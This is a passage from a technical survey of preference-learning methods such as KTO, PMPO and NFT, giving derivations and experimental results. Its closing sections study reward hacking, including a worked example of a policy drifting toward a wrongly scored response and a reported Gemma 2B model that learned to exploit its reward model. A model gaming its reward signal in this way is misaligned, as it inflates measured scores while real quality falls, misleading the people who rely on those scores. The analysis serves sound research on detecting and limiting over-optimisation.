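and maximises the average value, with adjustable weights for the two kinds of label. The reference point z is an estimate of KL(π ‖ π_ref), which measures how far the policy as a whole has moved. A desirable response gains value only if its log-probability rises by more than z. The curve flattens at both ends, so responses with extreme values of u have little effect on training. This protects the policy from mislabelled examples, but it can also make the policy ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

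| Method | Feedback needed | Responses used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised policy gradient | A score for any response, usually from a reward model | New samples from the current policy |
| DPO | Comparisons between two responses to a prompt | A fixed set of pairs |
| EM | A score or an accept label for each response | Samples from the reference policy |
| KTO | A desirable or undesirable label for each response | A fixed set, with no pairing |

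Most of the available data were comparisons, so Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled the preferred response in each pair as desirable and the other as undesirable. They call this assumption naive, since both responses may be good or both bad. KTO still did as well as DPO or better. When neither method was preceded by fine-tuning, KTO had a higher win rate than DPO, as judged by GPT-4, on Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. The difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion. On the Pythia models, the two methods did not differ significantly. With another 7-billion-parameter model, replacing DPO with KTO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 40.0% to 53.5%.

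Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested whether KTO depended on the pairs. They discarded 90% of the desirable responses, leaving most undesirable ones unpaired, and gave the remaining desirable ones more weight. The 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way still outperformed the same model trained with DPO. A version of PPO that trained on the fixed dataset, with rewards of only 1 and −1, also matched DPO on every model except the largest. On these datasets, a label for each response contained most of the useful information in a comparison. *MR-Align* (2025) later built on KTO to make reasoning models more factually accurate.

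KTO does not share the target π\*. Ethayarajh and colleagues illustrate the difference with raters who disagree about two responses. DPO's best policy can give more probability to the response that the minority prefers, if the reference policy favours it strongly enough. With a 60% majority and β = 0.1, the reference policy has to favour the minority's response by a factor of more than 58. With β = 1, a factor of 1.5 is enough. KTO's update always raises the majority's response relative to the other if both kinds of label have equal weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as an advantage of KTO, but in the Bayesian account DPO favours the minority's response because the prior is strong and the evidence is weak. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the reference policy contains knowledge that the raters lack.

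### When the annotator's type is hidden

The success probability in all these methods is an average over raters. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which annotators agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. If the disagreement comes from groups with different tastes, a single reward model learns a mixture of their preferences. EM can separate the groups, but in that case the hidden variable is the annotator's group, and EM fits reward models rather than the policy.

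Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with one reward model per group. The E-step assigns each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest joint probability to that person's choices. The M-step retrains each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it. If the first of two models gives each of a person's ten choices a probability of 0.6 and the second gives each 0.5, an ordinary E-step would assign that person to the first group with probability 0.86, assuming equally large groups. MaxMin-RLHF uses *hard assignment*, which sets this probability to 1. This is simpler but ignores the uncertainty. A policy-gradient method then trains a single policy, at each step increasing the reward of the group that the policy currently serves worst.

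Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with annotators simulated by GPT-4. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy for the same group fell to 42%, worse than guessing. In a separate test with 60 annotators from two equally large groups, EM placed everyone in the right group within four rounds. On one dataset, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 55.6% of comparisons judged by the minority's standards. A policy trained on a single reward model with the ten-to-one mixture did so in 45%. Real annotators are unlikely to fall into two such distinct groups, and the clustering test did not cover small minorities. *MPO* (2025), which shares only its name with the robot-control algorithm, criticises the method as unstable and computationally demanding because it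 balances competing objectives and trains several reward models.

*RE-PO* (2025) estimates a simpler hidden quantity, the reliability of each person's labels, with an EM-style procedure while training the policy. On a dataset with 227 human annotators, adding this procedure to DPO raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.7% to 41.1% on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test that corrects for response length. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 28.8% to 31.8%. Because the procedure treats disagreement as error, it may give less weight to a person with unusual but consistent tastes.

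EM-DPO combines the grouping of annotators with DPO, and learns the distribution of user types and a policy for each type. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) objects that EM makes training considerably more complex and offers no guarantees in this setting, and that the data may not identify the types without further assumptions. For example, if half the population always prefers A to B and the other half always prefers B to A, the comparisons split evenly, as they would if everyone chose at random. With one anonymous comparison per person, no algorithm can tell these two populations apart. Several comparisons from the same person can help, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites an argument that even then two-way choices can be insufficient, and that annotators may need to give richer answers.

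## Learning from rejected answers as well as preferred ones

EM fits the policy to accepted responses and gives rejected ones a weight of zero, so it makes no use of paid-for labels on rejected responses. DPO uses rejected responses, but only in pairs with preferred ones. Abdolmaleki and colleagues designed PMPO (preference-based MPO) to learn from accepted and rejected responses in any proportion, including from rejected responses alone.

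### The same target in terms of failure

Let p(F|y,x) be the probability that output y fails, so that p(S|y,x) = 1 − p(F|y,x), and let f be the share of the reference policy's outputs that fail for input x. The E-step's target is then

q(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) (1 − p(F|y,x)) / (1 − f).

This is the same distribution as before. The M-step still maximises the average of log π under q, but that average now splits into two parts:

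Σ q(y|x) log π(y|x) = ( E_ref[log π] − f E_rej[log π] ) / (1 − f).

Here E_ref is an average over everything the reference policy produces, and E_rej is an average over its failures only. The average over everything equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a term that does not depend on π. Multiplying the whole expression by (1 − f)/f gives the rejected-only objective:

−E_rej[log π(y|x)] − (1/f) KL(π_ref ‖ π), plus a constant.

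Maximising this objective lowers the log-probability of rejected outputs while keeping the policy close to the reference policy. The KL term follows from the derivation, and it is needed because rejected outputs alone contain no information about what the policy should produce instead.

In the running example, A, B and C fail with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, so f is 0.57 and the KL weight 1/f is 1.75. Of the rejected outputs, 70% are A, 26% are B and 4% are C. The policy that maximises the rejected-only objective is (0.233, 0.349, 0.419), the same target that EM gives from the success probabilities.

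PMPO replaces 1/f with an adjustable constant β, and combines the two kinds of feedback in one objective:

α E_acc[log π] − (1 − α) E_rej[log π] − β KL(π_ref ‖ π).

E_acc is the average over accepted outputs, and α sets their weight relative to rejected ones. Training uses only accepted outputs when α is 1 and only rejected outputs when α is 0.

### A factor that varies by prompt

In their appendix, Abdolmaleki and colleagues drop the factor f/(1 − f) as if it made no difference. This is correct for a single prompt, because multiplying an objective by a positive constant doesn't move its maximum. But f varies between prompts, so dropping the factor when there are many changes how much each one counts. Compared with fitting accepted outputs, the rejected-only objective gives a prompt 9 times the weight if 10% of its outputs fail and 0.11 times the weight if 90% fail.

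At the first gradient step, where the KL term has no effect, training on accepted outputs and training on rejected ones weight prompts differently. If p is the pass rate, fitting accepted outputs follows ∇p/p, while lowering the likelihood of rejected ones follows ∇p/(1 − p). A prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 therefore has a weight of 1.1 in the accepted-only objective and 10 in the rejected-only one, and the weights are swapped for a pass rate of 0.1. This means that training on rejections alone concentrates on prompts the policy has almost solved. In Davis and Recht's terms, the function h(p) is log p for accepted outputs and −log(1 − p) for rejected ones, and an equal mixture of the two is half the log-odds.

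If the program always labels the top two of four samples as preferred, f is one half for every prompt, so the dropped factor is 1 and the difference disappears. The difference would return with right-or-wrong labels in mathematics or coding, where pass rates differ widely between prompts.

### How strong the KL term must be

Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so an objective that rewards low log-probabilities for rejected outputs may have no maximum, and training would then keep lowering them. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that β must be high enough to prevent this. Simple algebra on their objective gives a value for β from the labels, though they do not derive it.

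With yes-or-no labels, the rejected-only objective for one prompt is a weighted sum of log π(y). The weight is β π_ref(y) for an accepted output and (β − 1/f) π_ref(y) for a rejected one. If β is below 1/f, rejected outputs have negative weights and the objective has no maximum. If β equals 1/f, their weights are zero, so the best policy is the EM target. If β is above 1/f, their weights are positive, and the best policy still produces some rejected outputs.

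Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a program accepts B and C but rejects A. The threshold is then 2. The results below are for exact gradient ascent on the three scores, starting from the reference policy.

| KL weight β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

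With a KL weight of 1.5, the objective has no maximum, but only because A's log-probability keeps falling, and the policy still settles close to the target. At 1 or below, the sum of the weights is no longer positive, and the more probable of the two accepted responses displaces the other. A KL weight somewhat below the threshold therefore does little harm, but a much lower one destroys the variety of the policy's good answers.

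By the same algebra, the threshold for the combined objective is (1 − α)/f, which is 1 when half the outputs are rejected and α = 0.5. Abdolmaleki and colleagues used β = 2 for rejected outputs alone, which equals the threshold for that case, and β = 0.5 for the combined objective, which is half its threshold. When half the outputs are rejected, training on accepted ones has the same average effect as adding 2α to the KL weight, so their combined setting is equivalent to the row for 1.5 in the table. They also state that β must exceed 1 − α for language models. For rejected outputs alone, this rule gives 1, the value below which the example collapses, rather than 2, the value at which a maximum exists.

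Using the same KL weight for all prompts causes a further problem with right-or-wrong labels. If only 10% of answers to a prompt are wrong, the threshold is 10, so a weight of 2 is far too low. If 90% are wrong, the threshold is 1.1, and with a weight of 2 the best policy still gives wrong answers 80% of the time. The KL weight β has the same effect as adding βf − 1 to every success probability, where f is the fraction of wrong answers, so a large weight weakens the update. A developer could avoid setting the weight too low or too high by estimating f for each prompt from the samples.

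### What rejected outputs can add

Accepted and rejected outputs lead to the same target for a given prompt. A policy trained on accepted outputs would therefore gain nothing from the rejected ones if it had unlimited samples and a perfect fit. Any benefit must come from limited data or imperfect fitting.

Learning from rejected outputs may make the gradient estimate less noisy. At the first gradient step, fitting accepted outputs is a policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0, while lowering the probability of rejected ones is a policy gradient with rewards of 0 and −1. These rewards differ only by a constant baseline, so the average gradient is the same apart from scale. But at a pass rate of 0.9, the average squared reward is 0.9 with accepted outputs and 0.1 with rejected ones. If the gradients of different outputs' log-probabilities are similar in size, the rejected outputs therefore give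 a much less noisy estimate. At a pass rate of 0.1, the accepted outputs do. Using both kinds, with the average reward subtracted as a baseline, gives an average squared reward of 0.09 at either pass rate.

The KL term also provides information without needing labels. For a language model, the program can compute the divergence exactly over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled response, including words that appear in no sample. For a robot whose reference policy is unknown, a large set of unlabelled attempts can be used instead, because minimising KL(π_ref ‖ π) amounts to imitating those attempts. Abdolmaleki and colleagues list the need for a good estimate of this term as a limitation of their method.

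Rejected outputs can also help with prompts that have no accepted output, but how much they help depends on the number of ways to fail. Suppose the pass rate is 0.001 and training removes wrong answers that make up 20% of the policy's output. If their probability is spread proportionally over the remaining answers, the pass rate rises only to 0.00125. Removing wrong answers helps far more if a few of them account for nearly all the failures, or if training against one also makes similar ones less likely.

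### PMPO's experiments

Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared three versions of PMPO, trained on preferred outputs, rejected outputs or both. They began with three standard mathematical test functions. In each round the policy proposed four points, and the program labelled the best two preferred and the other two rejected. All three versions found good solutions, so learning from rejections alone can work. A version of DPO that used the best and worst points performed about as well as PMPO with both kinds of feedback.

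The next tests used simulated bodies, including a humanoid that had to stand, walk and run. As in MPO, a second network predicted the value of actions, but the program used these values only to label the top two of four sampled actions as preferred. PMPO matched or beat MPO. DPO worked well when the actions were discrete. With Gaussian policies, it needed such a strong pull towards the reference policy that it learned slowly and ended with worse policies.

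A sweep of KL weights from 0 to 2 largely agrees with the algebra:

- **Rejected actions only.** Performance depended heavily on the weight, and learning required a value above 1.
- **Accepted actions only.** The weight made little difference. This fits the theory, because the accepted-only objective has a maximum even without a KL term. A larger weight only makes each update smaller, and the reference policy moves along with the updates.
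- **Both.** Learning was possible over a wider range, but the best results on all tasks required a weight above 0.5, the value that Abdolmaleki and colleagues used by default.

Weights between 1 and 2 can work for rejected actions because the program periodically replaces the reference policy, long before any probability reaches zero. Top-two labels also lower the threshold. In the earlier example with four samples per round, A fell in the bottom two 81% of the time rather than always, so the threshold was 1.62 instead of 2.

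A robot-stacking task gave the clearest result for rejected data. A simulated arm had to stack coloured shapes using camera images, and it learned only from a fixed set of 140,000 recorded attempts. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a value network on all the recordings, then used it to label actions in the first 40,000 attempts as accepted if their advantage was positive and rejected otherwise. They replaced the KL term with imitation of all 140,000 attempts.

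| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all attempts | 24 |
| Accepted actions and imitation | 26 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Rejected actions and imitation | 77 |
| Accepted actions, rejected actions and imitation | 93 |

Imitation copies bad actions along with good ones. The rejected term partly offsets this by lowering the probability of the bad actions that imitation makes more likely. Adding the accepted actions to imitation does not remove the bad ones, and the first 40,000 attempts contained too few good actions to learn from the good ones alone.

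Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed this dataset to make the effect strong. They don't report a run in which they labelled all 140,000 attempts and trained only on the accepted actions. The later attempts came from a policy that had learned more, so such a run might have closed much of the gap. The experiment shows that rejected data can be very valuable when most of the labelled data are bad, but it can't show how often that happens.

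Abdolmaleki and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on 500,000 prompts from real conversations, with top-two labels from a reward model. Reward rose faster when PMPO used both kinds of feedback than when it used either alone, and its results were competitive with DPO's. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's, but this advantage shrank later in training as the policy began to exploit the reward model. Training on rejected responses alone again worked only with a strong enough KL term.

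These results are better evidence that PMPO is flexible than that it outperforms other methods. DPO did about as well where it had suitable pairs, and there was little difference in the control experiments between learning from two labelled samples and from four. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also compared PMPO's loss with that of identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method related to DPO. Both losses raise the log-probability of the accepted response and lower that of the rejected one, but PMPO penalises the average of log(π_ref/π), while IPO penalises its variance.

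### Dreamer 4: PMPO inside a learned simulator

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) used a version of PMPO to train Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Dreamer 4 first learns a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how the game will respond to mouse and keyboard actions. Its policy then imitates recorded human play, and finally improves by reinforcement learning on sequences that the world model generates, so the agent never practises in the real game.

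The policy's success signal is the sign of an action's advantage, so actions with an advantage of zero or more count as accepted and all others as rejected. Using only the sign lets one agent learn 20 tasks without rescaling their returns, and according to Hafner and colleagues it ensures equal focus on every task. However, large losses count no more than small ones. An action that does slightly better than expected nine times in ten and fails disastrously the tenth time still counts as accepted in 90% of cases.

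Dreamer 4 weights accepted and rejected actions equally (α = 0.5) and uses a KL weight of 0.3. It also reverses the divergence from KL(π_ref ‖ π) to KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy that imitated human play. Hafner and colleagues did this to keep the agent's behaviour reasonable, since the new direction penalises actions that are rare in human play.

With the KL direction reversed, the method no longer follows PMPO's derivation. KL(π ‖ π_ref) stays finite as an action's probability falls to zero, but the gain from lowering a rejected action's log-probability is unbounded, so on a fixed batch no KL weight could balance the two. Dreamer 4 avoids this problem because it samples from the current policy, so an action that has become rare seldom appears in the samples and training stops pushing its probability down. The final stage of training is therefore closer to a policy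 gradient with accept-or-reject labels than to EM with a fixed target.

Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent obtained an item, before and after reinforcement learning in the world model.

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9 | 29.0 |
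| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The agent also became faster, taking 13.3 minutes on average to make an iron pickaxe in successful episodes, down from 17.0. An experienced human player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to obtain a diamond. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain one without practising in the game, though it succeeded in only seven of the 1,000 episodes.

The comparison shows that reinforcement learning in the world model helped, but it doesn't isolate PMPO's contribution, because Hafner and colleagues report no run with a different policy objective or with accepted actions only. The result does show that PMPO's accept-and-reject objective can work as part of a large system on a very long task.

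### A supervised method for wrong answers

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found another way to fit the same target to rejected answers. Their method, negative-aware fine-tuning, starts from the fact that the reference policy is a mixture of its successes and its failures. If p is the pass rate on a prompt, then

π_ref = p π⁺ + (1 − p) π⁻,

where π⁺ is the distribution of correct answers and π⁻ that of wrong ones. The EM target is π⁺. Since π_ref is known and the samples give an estimate of p, any candidate for π⁺ implies a candidate for π⁻:

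π⁻ = (π_ref − p π) / (1 − p), with the policy π in place of π⁺.

The program trains the policy on correct answers as usual. For wrong answers, it adjusts the policy to raise their probability under the implied π⁻, which lowers their probability under the policy. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, fitting the wrong answers alone leads to π⁺.

NFT differs from PMPO in how it limits the push on rejected answers. Let R be the ratio of a wrong answer's new probability to its old one. NFT's loss for that answer is −log[(1 − pR)/(1 − p)]. This loss reaches a finite minimum when the answer's probability falls to zero, so pushing further would not reduce it, and NFT needs no KL term to limit the push. The danger is that a wrong answer becomes more probable, because the loss grows without limit as R approaches 1/p.

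But NFT's wrong answers do not determine the proportions among correct ones unless the implied π⁻ must be a valid probability distribution. In the example where a program accepts B and C and rejects A, the policy (0, 1, 0) has the same loss on A as the target (0, 0.6, 0.4), although it implies a negative probability for B among the wrong answers. PMPO distinguishes between these policies through its KL term, which covers every output, and NFT does so by also training on the correct answers.

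In practice, NFT works token by token. Chen and colleagues found that very strong penalties made the results worse, so by default the penalty on a wrong answer that becomes more probable cannot exceed its value at the start of the update.

The NFT paper proves that NFT and GRPO have the same gradient while the policy is still the one that produced the samples, provided that NFT gives each prompt the weight √((1 − p)/p). The methods differ only once the policy changes, when GRPO cuts off the gradient for answers whose probability has changed too much and NFT reduces it gradually. The initial match fits the general result about the first step of EM's M-step.

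The prompt weight determines what NFT maximises. With equal weights, the first step follows ∇p/(1 − p), which favours nearly solved prompts, as PMPO does when it uses only rejected answers. A weight of 1 − p turns this into ∇p, the gradient of expected reward. Chen and colleagues found that both this weight and the one that matches GRPO worked better than equal weights. This is indirect evidence that the factor missing from PMPO's derivation could matter when pass rates vary.

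The main experiments compared NFT with rejection-sampling fine-tuning and several other methods on the same mathematics problems. The scores are average percentage accuracies over six test sets. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| DPO, in repeated rounds | 48.9 | – |
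| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

Learning from wrong answers added 3.4 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. Chen and colleagues estimate that correct answers still account for about 80% of the improvement in the 32-billion-parameter model. They suggest that wrong answers matter more in larger models because these already memorise well enough. Two models are too few to establish this, particularly because the smaller one was specially trained in mathematics and the larger one was not.

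The policy's entropy fell during rejection-sampling fine-tuning and rose with NFT, which is consistent with Xiong and colleagues' earlier finding that discarding wrong answers reduces variety. The experiment also supports the view that fine-tuning on correct answers lagged behind reinforcement learning mainly because it discarded the wrong ones, and that a supervised method that uses them can catch up.

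### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two kinds of feedback separately. One version gave correct answers a reward of 1 and ignored wrong ones, and another gave wrong answers −1 and ignored correct ones. A third, weighted REINFORCE, used both, with −1 for wrong answers and 0.1 for correct ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight sampled answers per problem, and obtained these scores in per cent.

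| Method | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training on wrong answers alone came close to PPO and GRPO when the model had one attempt per problem, and it kept the starting model's success rate with 256 attempts on MATH. Training on correct answers alone lowered that rate by 5.7 points. The AIME figures are less reliable, because the difference between 53.3% and 46.7% is only two problems.

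The two versions, which Zhu and colleagues describe as different objectives, are the same when averages are computed exactly, because their rewards differ only by a baseline of 1. Weighted REINFORCE is equivalent to using a baseline of 0.91 and a learning rate 1.1 times as high. The large differences in pass@256 must therefore come from sampling noise and from taking several steps on each batch.

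A single update shows how this can happen. Suppose again that the program accepts B and C and rejects A. If the policy samples B and training rewards it, B's score rises by 0.7 (times the learning rate), while A's falls by 0.5 and C's by 0.2, even though C is also correct. If the policy samples A and training penalises it, A's score falls by 0.5, while B's rises by 0.3 and C's by 0.2. Rewarding a correct answer takes probability from the other correct answers, and the policy then samples the rewarded one more often. Penalising a wrong answer gives more probability to all the alternatives, in proportion to what they already had.

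Training only on wrong answers also stops changing the policy on a prompt once all its sampled answers are correct, while training on correct answers, as RAFT++ does, keeps changing it. When Zhu and colleagues trained on wrong answers only, entropy on the test problems stayed close to the starting model's. It dropped quickly when they trained on correct answers only.

Penalising wrong answers relies on the policy's existing preferences, so it helps only if good alternatives already have a reasonable probability. Both models in the study belong to the Qwen family, which is strong in mathematics. One of them, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length before it answers, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Training on wrong answers alone raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with the mode switched on, while training on correct answers brought no improvement.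 The model already had the ability, so this experiment tests how well training can bring it out. Zhu and colleagues recommend weighted REINFORCE for models that start out strong.

### Which mistakes are worth learning from

Training on wrong answers could matter most for prompts for which the model produces no correct ones. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 16 answers per problem. Early in training, all 16 answers were wrong for nearly 45% of problems, and this was still true for about 35% at the end. GRPO gives all the answers to these problems a weight of zero.

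Feng and colleagues address this by penalising wrong answers more when the policy is more confident in them. They divide the policy's probability for an answer, π, by a number D and treat the result as the predicted probability that the answer is correct. D is 1 if the problem has only one correct answer and smaller if it has several. Fitting these predictions to the labels by maximum likelihood gives a wrong answer the reward −π/(D − π). With D equal to 1, a wrong answer that the policy gives half the time receives −1, and one it gives a tenth of the time receives −0.11. Because these rewards differ, GRPO can learn from a group of answers that are all wrong.

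This method, called LENS, also changes the ideal policy. The EM target keeps the reference policy's proportions among correct answers, but LENS is based on a prediction model in which the best policy is assumed to give them all the same probability. On MATH, LENS outperformed GRPO at every pass@k that Feng and colleagues tested, with both the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Most of the improvement came on the hardest problems, as one would expect if the previously unused answers were responsible.

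How much a model learns from a wrong answer also depends on the kind of mistake. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then uses them to improve the main model. It cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. This makes sense for a policy that already avoids obvious nonsense, since lowering the probability of an answer it would almost never write has little effect.

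But near misses contain mostly correct steps, and penalising the whole answer penalises those steps too. Tian and colleagues (2026), cited in the same paper, even found that training a model to reproduce failed reasoning can improve its performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Other researchers give partial credit to wrong answers or extract the correct steps from them, but Feng and colleagues point out that judging individual steps is laborious and hard to automate accurately.

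How strongly to penalise mistakes also depends on the age of the samples. Zhu and colleagues obtained good results by strongly emphasising wrong answers from the current policy. Feng and colleagues cite work by Arnal and colleagues (2025) in which reducing the influence of wrong answers helped when the samples came from an older policy. A possible reason follows from the algebra for PMPO. A wrong answer that has become rare almost disappears from fresh samples, but it appears as often as before in a fixed batch, so every further step lowers its probability again. A developer who adds rejected answers to a long M-step therefore needs a KL term or a bounded loss to prevent this.

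## What happens when the success signal is wrong

Reward models score some responses wrongly, answer keys contain mistakes and tests miss bugs. In *reward hacking*, a policy scores higher by exploiting such a flaw, without getting better at the task. A single round of EM resists this because it imitates responses that the policy already gives instead of searching for the highest possible score, but this resistance does not last over many rounds.

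### One wrong score

Suppose a fourth response, D, never succeeds, but the scorer wrongly gives it a score of 1.0. If 0.001 of C's probability moves to D, C has a probability of 0.199 and keeps its score of 0.9. One exact round of EM then raises D's probability from 0.001 to only 0.0023.

If each new policy becomes the next reference policy, the small gains compound. Each round multiplies the odds of D over C by 1/0.9, in line with the k-round formula. C starts out 199 times as probable as D, but D overtakes it after 51 rounds.

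| Rounds | Probability of D | Recorded score | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.430 | 0.429 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.598 | 0.596 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.900 | 0.886 |
| 30 | 0.106 | 0.911 | 0.805 |
| 51 | 0.520 | 0.952 | 0.432 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.005 |

The recorded score rises in every round because EM's guarantee applies to whatever signal the E-step uses. The true success rate peaks at around round 10 and is back near its starting value by round 51. The training scores don't reveal the turning point, so finding it takes an independent check. With exponential weights at a temperature of 0.2, the true success rate peaks after three rounds, and D overtakes C after 11.

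If the reference policy stays fixed, the exponential target at temperature 0.2 gives D a probability of only 0.6%. A policy gradient with a KL penalty of the same strength has the same optimum, so it offers the same protection. Temperature also matters, because one round at 0.018 is equivalent to 11 rounds at 0.2. The protection therefore comes from keeping the reference policy fixed and running few rounds at a moderate temperature, rather than from EM itself.

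EM can even reach D in fewer updates than a policy gradient. An exact policy-gradient step changes each response's score in proportion to the response's current probability, so the first step raises C's score by 0.094 times the learning rate and D's by only 0.0006 times the learning rate. D therefore falls further behind C at first. A complete M-step instead multiplies D's probability by the full factor, however rare D is.

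Objectives that favour rare successes are more sensitive to this kind of error. The first step's push on D's score is 0.6% of the push on C's under expected reward, but 28% under TailRL's full objective, because only D exceeds the pass marks between 0.9 and 1. The program-rewriting experiment by Ramasubramanian and colleagues does not test this risk, because copying the input was a mediocre solution there but its score was accurate.

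### Reward hacking with PMPO

In the Gemma 2B experiment by Abdolmaleki and colleagues, the trained model's lead over the original shrank as it began to exploit the reward model. The version of PMPO that used both kinds of feedback began exploiting it first, and midway through training it developed what they call a pathological behaviour. They replaced the reference policy at regular intervals, so small errors could compound as they do in the drift example.

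The top-two labels may have made this worse, because they don't reflect the size of D's lead. With these labels, D overtakes C after 10 exact rounds whether the scorer gives D 1.0 or 0.91. If EM used the scores as weights instead, D would need 480 exact rounds to overtake C with a score of 0.91.

Speed alone could also explain the result. The version with both kinds of feedback learned fastest, and a faster learner may reach a flaw in the reward model sooner. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the versions at equal reward-model scores.

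### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

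They compared two methods. *Best-of-n* draws n responses from the original policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning used PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. With both, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of KL(π ‖ π_ref), with the original policy as reference, the gold score's gain followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

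where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. According to these formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence where it peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement. The KL divergence of best-of-n is only log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but it reached a higher peak gold score.

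Best-of-n is the closest of these methods to EM, because it selects among samples from a fixed reference policy, as an E-step does. But strong selection can still be unsafe when the reference policy is fixed. In the drift example, best-of-16 returns D 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. Best-of-n also has no M-step and only one round, so its results can't establish how repeated EM would behave.

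Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without improving the gold score, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings. Larger proxy models and more comparisons did improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues also predict a benefit from retraining the reward model during training, but they didn't test this. If k successive reward models each cover an equal share of the distance d, the final gold score should rise by βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same and that distances add up. In the drift example, new labels at round 10 that scored D correctly would remove the problem while D was still at 1.4%.

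Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The over-optimisation formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

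None of these studies trains one policy by EM and another by a policy gradient against the same flawed reward, so the claim that EM is less prone to reward hacking has no direct experimental support. A direct comparison would use the same reference policy for both methods, replace it equally often, and measure true quality at equal proxy scores.

### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the recorded reward as true utility plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. They prove that, with such errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high recorded reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy, but no more true utility than the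 original.

In the proof, the policy gives a little extra probability to extreme errors. Suppose errors above x have probability 1/x². If the policy produces errors above a million with probability 0.00001, it gains at least 10 in average reward for a KL divergence of about 0.00015. With more extreme errors, the same gain requires even less divergence. If errors above x instead have probability e^(−x), the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10, however extreme the errors.

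Heavy tails also break the exponential E-step because they make the average of exp(r/T) infinite at every temperature, so the target distribution does not exist. A program would still compute weights from a finite batch, but the largest score would dominate them.

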